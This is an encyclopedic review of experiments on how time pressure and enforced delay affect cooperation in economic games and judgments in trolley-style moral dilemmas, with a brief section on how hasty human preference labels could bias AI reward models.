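# Effects of time pressure and enforced delay on moral and social judgments

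## What do experiments on fast and slow judgment change, and why?

Experiments on time and judgment test whether people answer moral and social questions differently when they must answer at once than when they must first wait. Since about 2010, psychologists and economists have studied this mostly with economic games, in which participants divide real money, and moral dilemmas, in which they judge an imagined harm. Researchers randomly assign participants to different time rules and compare their answers.

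In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) had 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeat an earlier study under a plan fixed in advance. Students read that each of four people had $4 and could put any part of it into a common project. Some were then told to decide "as quickly as possible", and within 10 seconds at most. They chose an amount with a slider while a clock counted down from 10, but the computer still accepted answers after the clock reached zero. Others in the same session were told to consider their decision carefully and to "wait and think for at least 10 seconds" while a clock counted up. Neither group knew that anyone in the room had different instructions.

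Each student got one of the screens at random, so if the hurried group gives more than the waiting group, by more than chance would explain, the screens caused the difference. Drawing a conclusion about how people think also requires a theory of what happens during those 10 seconds.

### The dual-process idea

Most of these experimenters have relied on the idea that thinking comes in two types. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 1 processing, or intuition, as autonomous: it runs without drawing on working memory, the limited store in which a person holds information while using it. Type 2 processing, or deliberation, does draw on working memory, and it allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps an imagined state of affairs apart from the real one. On their account a Type 1 process quickly yields a default answer, and that answer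 stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. (Some other theorists have the two types run side by side and compete.)

If this is right, researchers can study intuition and deliberation by controlling how long people have to decide. Deliberation takes time, so a short enough deadline should make people give their intuitive default before deliberation can alter it. Answers given after an enforced delay should reflect any changes that deliberation makes.

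Evans and Stanovich themselves give one reason this inference is weak. They say that speed often accompanies Type 1 processing but does not define it, and they list the belief that a fast answer must be a Type 1 answer among the field's fallacies. Someone who decided years ago what she thinks of freeloaders can apply a considered rule in two seconds, while someone torn between two gut feelings can take ten. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges a different assumption, which he calls exclusivity: that there is one kind of answer intuition cannot produce. He finds no solid evidence for it in research on logic, prosocial behaviour or morality. If intuition can produce either answer, a deadline need not favour one over the other.

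The dual-process idea also doesn't specify which answer is the default, so researchers have had to add that premise themselves, and for cooperation they have added opposite ones. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, which Bouwmeester and colleagues tested, people who benefit from cooperation in daily life come to cooperate by habit, and deliberation in an anonymous one-off game leads them to realize that selfishness earns more. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, compare this with a self-control account, on which people's first impulse is selfish and cooperating takes willpower. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that haste raises cooperation, while the self-control account predicts that haste lowers it. For moral dilemmas, the best-known proposal is the psychologist Joshua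 Greene's, which holds that people intuitively recoil from harming a person, while deliberation leads them to consider the number of lives saved.

### Time rules and their controls

Time pressure is an instruction or deadline that requires a person to answer within a short time. Enforced delay forbids a person to answer until a set time has passed, from 10 seconds to a day. A self-paced condition imposes neither.

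How strict a time limit is depends on how much participants have to read. In *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior*, Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues set the dividing line between fast and slow responses at 15 seconds, after a pilot in which people with no time instruction took a median of 17 seconds. Isler and colleagues first used a 10-second limit in a public goods game. They concluded from participants' own reports that this left time to deliberate, so they cut the limit to 5 seconds in their next study.

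Many experiments compare time pressure with enforced delay but include no self-paced group. Everett and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear which condition changed behavior. Suppose 60% of hurried participants cooperate and 50% of delayed ones do. Time pressure could have raised cooperation from a self-paced rate of 50%, delay could have lowered it from 60%, or each could have shifted it five points from 55%. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a real procedure, since in most of them people already answer at their own pace. Everett and colleagues therefore ran three groups (under 15 seconds, at least 15 seconds, no instruction), and Isler and colleagues included a group with no limit alongside the 10-second limit and the 10-second wait in their first study.

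People without a deadline may still decide quickly. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, self-paced participants were told to take their time and deliberate carefully, yet their median time to decide whether to cooperate was 3.6 seconds. The hurried group had a 5-second deadline. A comparison like this may find little difference simply because most people would have decided within the deadline anyway.

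Participants also break time rules, exceeding time limits more often than they cut short enforced delays, and researchers have tried several remedies. Participants in *Is intuition really cooperative?* learned beforehand that they would forfeit any extra earnings from the task if they answered outside the prescribed time. Everett and colleagues had everyone play practice versions of their game first, so that few would need longer than the limit.

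The instructions create another difficulty. Telling participants to "carefully consider" instructs them how to think as well as when to answer. They may take it as a hint about the kind of answer the experimenter wants, so a difference between groups could come partly from the wording and not just the timing. Experimenters also have to check whether the delay makes participants reflect.

All these designs compare different people, whereas the two-response method asks one person the same question twice, first in haste and then with time to think. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) used this method in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*. Participants saw a grid with crosses in four of its nine squares for two seconds and memorised it. They then had four seconds to make a choice about money, and the background turned yellow after three. Next, they rated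 how hard the decision was and picked the memorised grid out of four. They then made the same choice again, with no deadline and nothing to remember. The researchers set the four-second limit by having a few other people just read the items and click at random, which took 3.4 seconds on average.

Asking the same people twice shows who changed their mind and in which direction, which comparing two separate groups cannot do. However, people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Bago and colleagues checked for this with another group who answered only once, at their own pace. That group's choices did not differ significantly from the main group's final answers.

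Researchers also try to alter deliberation by means other than time. In cognitive load studies, participants hold something in memory, such as a grid of crosses, while they decide, which leaves less working memory for deliberation. In depletion studies, participants first tire themselves with a demanding task or go without sleep, on the theory that tired people deliberate less. Some experimenters instead tell participants to rely on emotion or on reason.

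### The games and the dilemmas

In the public goods game that the two students played, the experimenter doubles whatever the four players contribute and divides the result equally among them. A player who contributes c dollars ends with

4 − c + (2 × total contributions) ÷ 4.

If all four players give their full $4, the $16 pot becomes $32 and each leaves with $8, compared with $4 if all keep everything. But a player who keeps his $4 while the others give theirs leaves with $10, and the others leave with $6 each. A lone contributor leaves with $2, and the other three with $6 each. Each dollar given returns two dollars to the group but only 50 cents to the giver, whatever anyone else does. Giving the full $4 therefore always costs the giver $2, so purely selfish players would give nothing.

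Researchers vary this game in ways that matter. Isler and colleagues compared it with a "maintenance" version in which the common pot starts with 40 tokens and each of four players may withdraw up to 10. Leaving a token in the pot has the same consequences as contributing one, but the player is refraining from taking instead of giving. Everett and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, a related game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, mutual cooperation paid each player 50 cents, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 70 cents, the highest possible payoff.

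In the dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other cannot refuse or retaliate. Bago and colleagues gave their dictators two ways to split 100 points, for example 61 for oneself and 39 for the other, or 51 and 49. In this example, the fairer split leaves the dictator with 10 fewer points. In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. If an offer gives the proposer 9 points and the responder 1, a responder who rejects it gives up 1 point to deprive the proposer of 9. Bago and colleagues class such a rejection as prosocial because the responder sacrifices a point to punish selfishness, but a responder could also reject the offer out of spite.

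In sacrificial dilemmas, participants judge whether to harm one person to save several. In the switch case, which comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and turning a switch would send it onto a side track where it would kill one. In the footbridge case, from Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet most people accept turning the switch and most reject the push. Psychologists call a response consequentialist if the person accepts the harm because more people survive, and deontological if the person rejects it because such harm is wrong. But participants usually give only a yes, a no or a rating, so researchers who use these labels are guessing at the reason. Someone who accepts the push may want to save more lives, or may just not mind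 harming the person.

### Average shift, noise and divergence

Time can affect a set of answers in at least three ways, and comparing group averages reliably detects only one of them. Suppose an experimenter hurries 100 people through a dilemma in which 60 of them would accept the sacrifice at their own pace.

Suppose 60 of 100 people would accept without time pressure. An average shift means that haste pushes people in the same direction, so ten who would have accepted now refuse and nobody moves the other way. Noise means that haste makes answers more random. If a representative 20 of the 100 panic and click anywhere, about 10 of them accept, along with 48 of the other 80, for a total of about 58. Divergence means that haste moves different people in opposite directions, so 15 acceptors refuse and 15 refusers accept.

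| Effect of haste | Accept, self-paced | Accept, hurried | People whose answer differs | If hurried a second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 60 | 50 | 10 | The same 10 differ |
| Noise | 60 | about 58 | about 10 | A partly different set differs |
| Divergence | 60 | 60 | 30 | The same 30 differ |

Anyone who looked only at the totals would report an effect in the top row and probably none in the others, although divergence changed three times as many answers. Noise can also look like an average shift, because random answers move any lopsided result towards an even split. If 90 of the 100 had been willing to accept, the same 20 random clickers would have lowered the total to about 82, and a reader might well conclude that time pressure makes people more deontological.

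To check whether participants were choosing at random, Bago and colleagues mixed in control questions where the fairer split also paid the dictator more. Random choosers would take that split half the time, and participants took it in 77% of cases. On the main questions, dictators switched from selfish to fair between the hasty and final answers on 8.8% of trials, and from fair to selfish on 7.6%. About one answer in six changed, but the overall rate of selfishness fell by only about one percentage point. Those figures fit divergence, but noise would also produce switching in both directions. To separate the two, researchers would have to hurry the same people on the same question more than once and see whether they switch in the same direction again.

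### Preference labels

A preference label is a person's recorded choice between two outputs of an AI model. The person, often a paid labeller, reads a request and two candidate replies and marks the better one. Developers use such labels to compare models, and also to train them. In a common method they fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r, so that the probability of a labeller preferring reply A to reply B is

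1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

They then adjust the AI model until its replies get high scores. Anything that influenced the labellers therefore affects the scores and, through them, the model's behaviour.

A labeller working through a long queue has reason to be quick. They may prefer a reply at a glance because it flatters the user or sounds sure of itself, then reject it after checking a fact in it, so a developer would want to know which verdict the training data contain. If haste shifts the average judgment, collecting more labels would not correct the shift, since every hasty label would lean the same way. Noise does less harm. If 80% of considered labels favour reply A, the formula puts its score 1.39 above B's. Replacing a fifth of the labels with coin flips lowers the share to 74% and the gap to about 1.05, but A still wins, and extra labels make the estimate steadier. If haste causes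 groups to diverge, the pooled labels could come out the same at either pace, but a model trained only on nurses' labels, for instance, might differ depending on how long the nurses had to think.

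## Do people cooperate more when they must decide quickly?

Telling people to hurry makes almost no difference, on average, to how much they cooperate. The idea that haste makes people more generous became well known in 2012. It rests largely on analyses that excluded participants who didn't follow the timing instructions, which can create a difference that haste did not cause.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

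The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis, which traces generosity in one-off games to heuristics, or rules of thumb, formed in daily life. Most people spend their days among the same relatives, neighbours and workmates, who return favours and remember slights, so helping usually benefits them in the long run. They need a moment's thought to realise that nobody in the laboratory can return a favour or punish them.

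The hypothesis allows that some people have selfish habits, for example because their surroundings reward selfishness. But it implies that in an anonymous one-off game, deliberation can make people more selfish and never more cooperative. Under time pressure, habitual cooperators should therefore give more than they would on reflection, while habitually selfish people should give about the same. Average contributions should rise or stay the same, so a fall would count against the hypothesis.

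It also follows that where cooperation is profitable, for instance because the other player can retaliate in the next round, habit and calculation lead to the same choice, so decision time should not matter. The effect should also be smaller among people who have played many laboratory games, since they have had the chance to learn that generosity loses money in them.

### The 2012 experiments

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, reported ten studies with economic games. They found that people who decided faster cooperated more, but this alone doesn't show that speed causes generosity, since generous people might just find the choice easy. In Studies 6 and 7, they therefore randomly assigned people playing a public goods game to decide within 10 seconds or to wait 10 seconds before deciding. Study 6 recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk,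 a website for short paid tasks, and Study 7 tested students in a laboratory. In Study 7, hurried students gave 58% of their money on average and delayed students gave 42%.

Those averages cover only the students who obeyed the time instructions. About half of the hurried participants took longer than 10 seconds, and Rand, Greene and Nowak excluded them. When Bouwmeester and colleagues included everyone from Study 7, the hurried students averaged 49.4% and the delayed students 40.8%. This reduced the difference from about 15 percentage points to 8.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00, so the data are reasonably consistent with anything from a slight fall in cooperation to a large rise. With everyone included, Study 6 also showed no significant difference, but the two studies combined did.

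### The replication in 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated Study 7 with 3,596 students, a much larger sample that could narrow that range. They used the original materials, which Rand supplied. Rand also advised on the plan and suggested adding on-screen clocks, which the original study lacked.

The main intent-to-treat analysis compared everyone assigned to hurry with everyone assigned to wait, whether or not they obeyed. Students assigned to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those assigned to wait, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Results in individual laboratories ranged from 9.36 points less to 7.87 points more, about the spread expected from chance alone.

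The instructions did change how long students took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the delayed group between 22 and 34. At the other, in Allahabad, India, both groups averaged more than 40 seconds, but excluding it did not change the overall pattern. Hurried students typically took about half as long as delayed students and gave practically the same amount.

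Even so, only 34.1% of hurried students answered within the 10-second limit, while 92.5% of delayed students waited as instructed. The researchers had planned to run a compliant-only analysis if more than a tenth of participants broke the time rule. This analysis, like Rand, Greene and Nowak's, included only participants who obeyed the rule. In it, hurried students gave 10.37 points more than delayed students.

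### How leaving people out can produce a gap

Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of people. Dropping participants because of something they did during the experiment can upset that balance. Here, complying meant deciding quickly in one group and slowly in the other, so the compliant-only analysis removed most slow students from the hurried group and a few quick ones from the delayed group. If quick people are more generous to begin with, the hurried group will look more generous even if haste has no effect.

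Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to each of two groups. Each group has 400 fast deciders, who give 72% of their money, and 600 slow deciders, who give 54%. The time rules don't change what anyone gives, so each full group averages 61.2%.

Under time pressure, 70% of the fast deciders and 10% of the slow deciders answer in time. That leaves 280 fast and 60 slow people, who average

(280 × 72 + 60 × 54) ÷ 340 = 68.8%.

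Under enforced delay, 85% of the fast deciders and 97.5% of the slow deciders wait long enough. That leaves 340 fast and 585 slow people, who average

(340 × 72 + 585 × 54) ÷ 925 = 60.6%.

Among people who obeyed the time rule, contributions differ by 8.2 points between conditions, even though the rule had no effect. If fast and slow deciders differed by about 23 points instead of 18, the gap between conditions would match the replication's 10.37 points.

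This invented example resembles what happened in the replication. The table compares it with averages calculated from the figures Bouwmeester and colleagues published for each laboratory, counting every student equally.

| Group | Example: people | Example: average given | Replication: people | Replication: average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, answered in time | 340 | 68.8% | 618 | 69.5% |
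| Hurried, answered late | 660 | 57.3% | 1,186 | 56.3% |
| Delayed, waited | 925 | 60.6% | 1,658 | 60.8% |
| Delayed, answered too soon | 75 | 68.4% | 134 | 71.8% |

In the replication, students who answered within 10 seconds gave about 70%, whether they were told to hurry or to wait, and slower students gave about 59%. Answering quickly may explain part of this 11-point gap, but at least some of it must come from the kind of person who answers quickly. About 34 in every 100 students in the hurried group answered within 10 seconds, against 7 in the delayed group. If answering quickly raised contributions by the full 11 points, the hurried group as a whole should have given about 3 points more than the delayed group, but the top of the confidence interval for that difference was 1.86.

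Bouwmeester and colleagues make a related argument about the hurried group's average, which combines students who met the deadline with students who missed it. If time pressure made those who met the deadline more generous but left the overall average the same, it must have made those who missed it less generous. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, that would mean the students who missed the deadline deliberated more than the students who were told to wait and think. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and in nearly every laboratory the students who missed the deadline spent less time deciding than those told to wait.

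### What the pooled experiments show

Researchers have also tried to settle the question by meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into one weighted average. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The experimenters used time limits, memory tasks, tiring exercises or direct instructions to make people rely on intuition or deliberation.

The main subset was 51 studies, with 15,850 participants, of what Rand calls pure cooperation, in which the selfish choice always earns more. People pushed towards intuition cooperated 17.3% more than people pushed towards deliberation, a relative increase equal to about 6 percentage points of the money available. In strategic cooperation, where cooperating can pay, Rand found no significant difference, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. But only 16 studies, with about 1,800 participants, tested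 strategic cooperation, too few to rule out a modest effect.

The 6-point figure again excludes people who broke the rules, and it drops to about 4 when everyone is included. In the studies that used time pressure, the difference was 4.3 points among people who followed the rules and 1.3 points among all participants. Results also varied between research teams. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that 12 of the 27 time-limit studies in Rand's collection came from research groups unconnected with the original team, and none of the 12 found that time pressure raised cooperation. Rand's tests found no sign of publication bias (the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished), but they don't explain why the teams' results differed.

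In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments with a total of 29,315 participants. They used 44 of Rand's 51 studies, added newer ones, including the replications by 21 laboratories, and analyzed all participants in the condition they were assigned to. Several of these researchers had earlier published experiments that found no effect of time pressure, so this meta-analysis, like Rand's, came from people with a stake in the dispute.

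They found that pushing people towards intuition raised cooperation by an average of 2.19 points, which was statistically significant but about half of Rand's figure for all participants. Results from individual experiments ranged from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 32, and chance could not explain about 62% of the variation between them. Much of this variation came from six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion over reason, which averaged a rise of 15.5 points. The other 76 experiments averaged a rise of 1 point, which was not significant (p = 0.076), and the share of variation beyond chance among them was about 20%.

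Whether to remove the six experiments is a matter of judgment. Kvarven and colleagues suspect that participants who are told to rely on emotion interpret this as a request to be nice. If so, the experiments measure how willing people are to do what they think is being asked of them. However, Kvarven and colleagues singled out these experiments only after seeing how much results varied between methods, and instructions about emotion might be the only method that changes how people think. They consider this second explanation less plausible because the social heuristics hypothesis doesn't explain why only that method should work.

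The choice hardly matters for the effect of time pressure, because the six experiments used instructions about emotion, not deadlines. In the time-pressure experiments alone, cooperation rose by an average of 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

An effect that small would be very hard to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two equal groups, when contributions vary with a standard deviation of s, researchers need a total sample of about

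4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d².

If the standard deviation is 40 points, as Kvarven and colleagues assume, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 50,000 participants. An experiment with 300 participants would have the same chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about 13 points. If the true effect is around 1 point, an experiment that small will reach significance only when chance greatly exaggerates the difference.

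Rand (2019) disputed this conclusion in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, where he responded to an early version of the analysis by pooling 91 experiments on pure cooperation. He attributed Kvarven and colleagues' null result to their leaving out sequential games, in which one player moves after seeing what the other has done. When Kvarven and colleagues included such games in several versions of their analysis, the effect was still small and non-significant without the six emotion experiments. Rand, too, now included participants who had broken the rules, but he argued that many experiments had failed to find an effect because too many people ignored the time limit or misunderstood the game.

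### Could poor experiments be hiding an effect?

The complaint about disobedience has some merit. If a participant is told to answer within 10 seconds and takes 30, counting her as hurried makes any effect of hurrying look smaller. Bouwmeester and colleagues acknowledge that an intent-to-treat analysis can understate an effect for this reason.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The instruction to hurry raised the share of students answering within 10 seconds from about 7.5% to 34.1%, or by 26.6 points. If it affected contributions only by getting those extra students under the limit, the effect on them would be the overall difference divided by 0.266:

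−0.37 ÷ 0.266 ≈ −1.4 points.

Dividing the ends of the confidence interval in the same way gives a range from about −10 to 7, so the replication alone does not rule out a rise of up to 7 points among students who met the deadline because of the instruction. This calculation favors the hypothesis, because it assumes that cutting someone's decision time from 30 seconds to 13 has no effect. Still, the experiment is a weak test of what happens to people who meet the deadline, because two-thirds of the hurried group missed it.

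Rand had earlier dealt with this problem by comparing only the participants who obeyed. He justified this by saying that obedience was unrelated to the characteristics researchers had recorded. But Kvarven and colleagues reanalysed data from one of his papers and found that the people who obeyed differed from those who didn't. Even if the two groups were similar in age and sex, they may differ in something nobody measured, such as how easily they make decisions. Kvarven and colleagues also checked whether effects were larger in experiments where a larger share of participants obeyed, as they should be if disobedience were hiding a real effect. They found no clear relationship, either across all methods or among the time-limit experiments.

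Participants' experience is another possible explanation. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, describe earlier findings that time pressure has less effect on people who have played laboratory games before. In their own experiment, time pressure raised contributions when they presented the public goods game as a competition but not when they used the usual cooperative wording. Experienced participants could explain a missing effect like the one with cooperative wording. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues analyzed only the 2,000 students who had never done anything like the game, the hurried students gave 2.19 points less than the delayed ones, which is further from the predicted increase than the result for all participants.

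The replication also tested the idea that people learn to cooperate by living among others who cooperate. If so, time pressure should increase cooperation more among people who trust others. But students who reported more trust did not respond more strongly to the instruction to hurry, and the effect was no larger in laboratories with more trusting students.

Misunderstanding the game could bias the results in either direction. People who wrongly believe that contributing earns them the most money have no selfish reason to give less after thinking it over, so a sample with many such people could conceal intuitive generosity. Time pressure might also cause confusion, a possibility that Goeschl and Lohse (2018) investigate in *Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?* If it does, hurried people might give more by mistake.

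In the replication, 36% of students got at least one of two questions wrong about which contribution would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. Among those who got both right, the hurried students still gave 0.64 points less than the delayed ones, so confusion does not seem to have masked a positive effect of time pressure on giving.

In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer put time limits on the comprehension questions as well, to test whether haste causes confusion. Hurried and delayed participants answered them about equally well. One analysis suggested that time pressure raised contributions only among people who understood the game, but the estimates for those who did and did not understand it were so imprecise that they overlapped widely.

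Passing both questions is also a crude measure of understanding, because combining the answers into a single score can hide how each one relates to contributions. When Isler and colleagues looked at the two answers separately in later research, they found that people who knew how to earn the most for themselves contributed slightly less than those who didn't, while people who knew how to earn the most for the group contributed considerably more.

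### Experiments in which people obeyed

The best way to deal with participants who disobey time limits is to get nearly everyone to obey, so that it hardly matters whether researchers exclude the few who don't. Isler, Maule and Starmer did this with 935 British adults in *Is intuition really cooperative?* by making earnings depend on obedience and having participants practise with the on-screen slider before learning about the game. Under time pressure 90.0% obeyed, and under delay 92.7% did.

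Participants received one of three sets of instructions. With the short instructions from 2012, hurried participants contributed 7.44 points more than delayed ones. The confidence interval just included zero (−0.22 to 15.10), but the difference was significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.025). Excluding the rule-breakers barely changed the difference (7.12 points). With longer instructions full of formulas and worked examples, hurried participants contributed 0.49 points less than delayed ones. With an on-screen calculator for trying out different contributions, they contributed 4.75 points more, but this difference was not significant.

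Isler, Maule and Starmer had expected this pattern. They reasoned that mathematical instructions would make everyone deliberate before the timed decision began, so time pressure would have little effect. They described the result as the first evidence for intuitive cooperation from a time-pressure experiment run independently of Rand's group.

That reading is reasonable, but the three results are also close enough to have come from a single modest effect, or from no effect. They average a rise of about 4 points, with a confidence interval that would reach just below zero. The longer instructions did not help people understand the game. With them, 32% answered both comprehension questions correctly, compared with 43% for the short version and 51% for the calculator.

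Everett and colleagues also concluded from their experiment that deliberation reduces cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues included that experiment when they pooled only studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Most of those studies came from the 21-laboratory replication. Across the pooled studies, cooperation rose by an average of 0.79 points, which was not statistically significant.

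A limit of 10 seconds may be too long. People can usually read the rules for as long as they like before the clock starts on a separate screen, so they can make up their minds before they are under time pressure. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) describes an experiment that prevented this by putting the rules and the decision on one screen and applying the time limit to both. Extreme time pressure lowered cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the opposite of what the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. However, people who have to rush through the rules may also fail to understand them.

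Isler and colleagues shortened the time limit without rushing participants' reading. Their two preregistered studies had 3,653 participants in total, far more than the 2018 experiment that the same three researchers ran with the economist Simon Gächter. In the first study, 93.6% of hurried participants answered within 10 seconds and 88.9% of delayed participants waited. Hurried participants contributed an average of 6.31 tokens out of 10 and delayed participants 6.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

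In the second study, with a 5-second limit, hurried players contributed an average of 6.20 tokens and delayed players 6.50. This small difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043). It came from the maintenance version of the game, where hurried players left about 6 percentage points less in the pot than delayed players. In the ordinary game, the two groups contributed almost the same amount.

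The social heuristics hypothesis gets slightly more support from the share of people who contributed nothing. In the ordinary game with the 5-second limit, 0.8% of hurried players gave nothing, compared with 4.8% of delayed players, as one would expect if deliberation makes a few people selfish. But Isler and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and in their first study slightly more hurried players than delayed players gave nothing (3.1% against 2.0%).

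## Does haste make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several?

Nearly every experiment that puts a time limit on sacrificial dilemmas tests Joshua Greene's dual-process model of moral judgment, which predicts that people in a hurry will more often refuse to harm one person to save several. The first experiments supported this prediction, but most larger ones did not. In one with over a thousand participants, hurried people were more willing to push a man off a footbridge to save several others. A meta-analysis of 68 studies, which also covers other ways of limiting deliberation, found an average effect close to zero.

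### Greene's model and its prediction

In 2001, Greene and his colleagues tried to explain why most people accept turning the switch but not pushing the man. They proposed that imagining the push triggers a quick, strong emotional reaction against it, while imagining the switch triggers a weak one or none. On this model, people who approve of the push must override that reaction by reasoning about the number of lives, which takes time and effort. Type 1 processing would therefore typically lead to deontological answers and Type 2 processing to consequentialist ones.

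They called cases like the footbridge personal dilemmas, in which the agent does serious bodily harm to a particular person and does more than deflect an existing threat. Dilemmas that lack at least one of these features, such as the switch case, are impersonal.

Their first evidence came from brain scans and response times. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when participants considered personal dilemmas, and participants who approved of the harm in those dilemmas took unusually long to do so. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the scans showed a difference between dilemmas but did not show that people who accepted the harm used different parts of the brain from people who rejected it.

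In 2008 Greene and colleagues tried to interfere with deliberation directly by having 82 students search for digits while they judged personal dilemmas. The search slowed their consequentialist answers by about 0.75 seconds but not their deontological ones, which fits the model. However, the students accepted the harm just as often as they did without the search.

People can be slow to answer for reasons other than overriding an emotion, so limiting their time is a better test than measuring how long they take. If people need time to override their emotional reaction to the push, a deadline should make them refuse more often in personal dilemmas. It should make no difference in impersonal dilemmas, where they have little emotion to override. This second prediction distinguishes Greene's model from the possibility that people in a hurry say no more often whatever the dilemma.

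### The first deadlines

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this on 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read each dilemma on one screen, for up to 35 seconds, and on the next screen said whether the proposed action was morally right. Half had at most 8 seconds to answer, with a countdown above the question, and the other half had to wait 3 minutes before answering. Suter and Hertwig chose ten dilemmas that had divided a pilot group about evenly, so that answers could shift in either direction.

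They expected the deadline to matter most in the three personal dilemmas where the harm was a means to saving the others. In one of these, the crying baby case, a group in hiding can survive only if someone smothers an infant whose cries would give them away. Across the three dilemmas, the hurried students refused the harm 52% of the time and the delayed students 31% (p = 0.011). The hurried students refused slightly less often than the delayed students in two personal dilemmas where the harm was a side effect (21% against 26%) and slightly more often in the impersonal dilemmas (42% against 35%), but neither difference was significant.

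Random answering under time pressure doesn't explain the main result. Students who answered at random would have refused about half the time, but the same hurried students refused only 21% of the time when the harm was a side effect.

In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig set no time limit but told half of the 80 students to answer as quickly and intuitively as possible, and the rest to deliberate for as long as they liked. The quick group took 4.5 seconds on average and the deliberating group 12.1. In the dilemmas where harming one person was the means of saving the others, the quick group refused to do it 50% of the time and the deliberating group 32% (p = 0.034).

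Finding the same pattern in two experiments strengthens the evidence, but both experiments used the same three dilemmas and had only 33 to 40 students in each group. Suter and Hertwig also ran a different statistical test on the same answers, which gave one-tailed p-values of 0.032 and 0.037. The two-tailed values would be about 0.064 and 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

It is also unclear whether deliberation was responsible. Another 34 students spent the 3 minutes on a distracting task and then gave an intuitive answer. They refused 31% of the time, the same as the students who had deliberated for 3 minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control the first gut reaction. A simpler possibility is that the reaction fades within 3 minutes whether or not anyone reasons about it, so the delay would change the answer without Type 2 processing.

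Other early experiments at least partly agreed with Suter and Hertwig. In a series of experiments with 508 participants, Cummins and Cummins (2012) also found that people with less time gave fewer consequentialist answers. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) compared time pressure with a self-paced condition in two experiments, with 123 and 204 participants, and varied how many people the sacrifice would save. Time pressure reduced acceptance of the sacrifice when it would save a handful of people, but not when it would save hundreds. This fits poorly with a model on which any attention to numbers requires deliberation, because the hurried participants evidently took in the number when it was large enough.

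### Larger experiments

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a time-pressure experiment with 1,102 participants, about 16 times as many as in Suter and Hertwig's. The participants were students in Sweden and Austria and a broader group of adults in the United States. Each dilemma appeared on its own screen. Participants had to either answer within 35 seconds, with a timer running, or wait 35 seconds before entering an answer.

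Everyone judged four dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases. In one of the other two, a hospital watchman can divert poisonous fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the other, throwing an injured person overboard would keep a lifeboat from sinking.

| Dilemma | Type | Accepted harm, time pressure | Accepted harm, enforced delay | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
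| Switch | Impersonal | 66% | 59% | 0.016 |
| Fumes | Impersonal | 59% | 55% | 0.28 |
| Footbridge | Personal | 25% | 15% | below 0.001 |
| Lifeboat | Personal | 46% | 51% | 0.060 |
| All four together | | 48.6% | 45.3% | 0.10 |

Only the lifeboat result matches the prediction of Greene's model, and it became significant (p = 0.036) after Tinghög and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and country. The lifeboat case is unusual, though, because the injured person will die whatever happens. In the footbridge case, the standard example of a personal dilemma, hurried people accepted the push 10 percentage points more often than people who had waited.

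Careless answering by the hurried participants would not explain why they accepted both the push and the switch more often. Only a small minority accept the push, so random answers would raise acceptance. To lift it from 15% to 25%, about 29% of the hurried group would have had to click at random. But that much random clicking would have lowered acceptance of the switch from 59% to about 56%, when it actually rose to 66%. Missing answers can't account for the footbridge result either. The published counts imply that about 20 of the 543 hurried participants gave no answer to a given dilemma, and even if all of them would have refused to push, the gap would still be about 9 points.

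Suter and Hertwig's hurried students spent about 27 seconds reading each dilemma and 3 seconds answering, which is close to the 35 seconds that a defender of Greene's model could call generous. The two experiments differ more in their delayed conditions. Suter and Hertwig made people wait 3 minutes after reading, whereas someone in Tinghög and colleagues' delayed group could spend most of the 35 seconds reading and answer soon afterwards. Tinghög and colleagues may therefore have compared people who had little time to deliberate with people who had only slightly more.

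Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure could make people more intuitive. In a separate session, they offered participants an imaginary prize for drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The large bowl had more coloured beans but worse odds, at 9% compared with 10% in the small bowl. Under time pressure, 33.8% picked the large bowl, compared with 18.3% after a delay. The limits in that session were 7 and 20 seconds, so the check provides little evidence about how a 35-second limit affects responses to a trolley dilemma.

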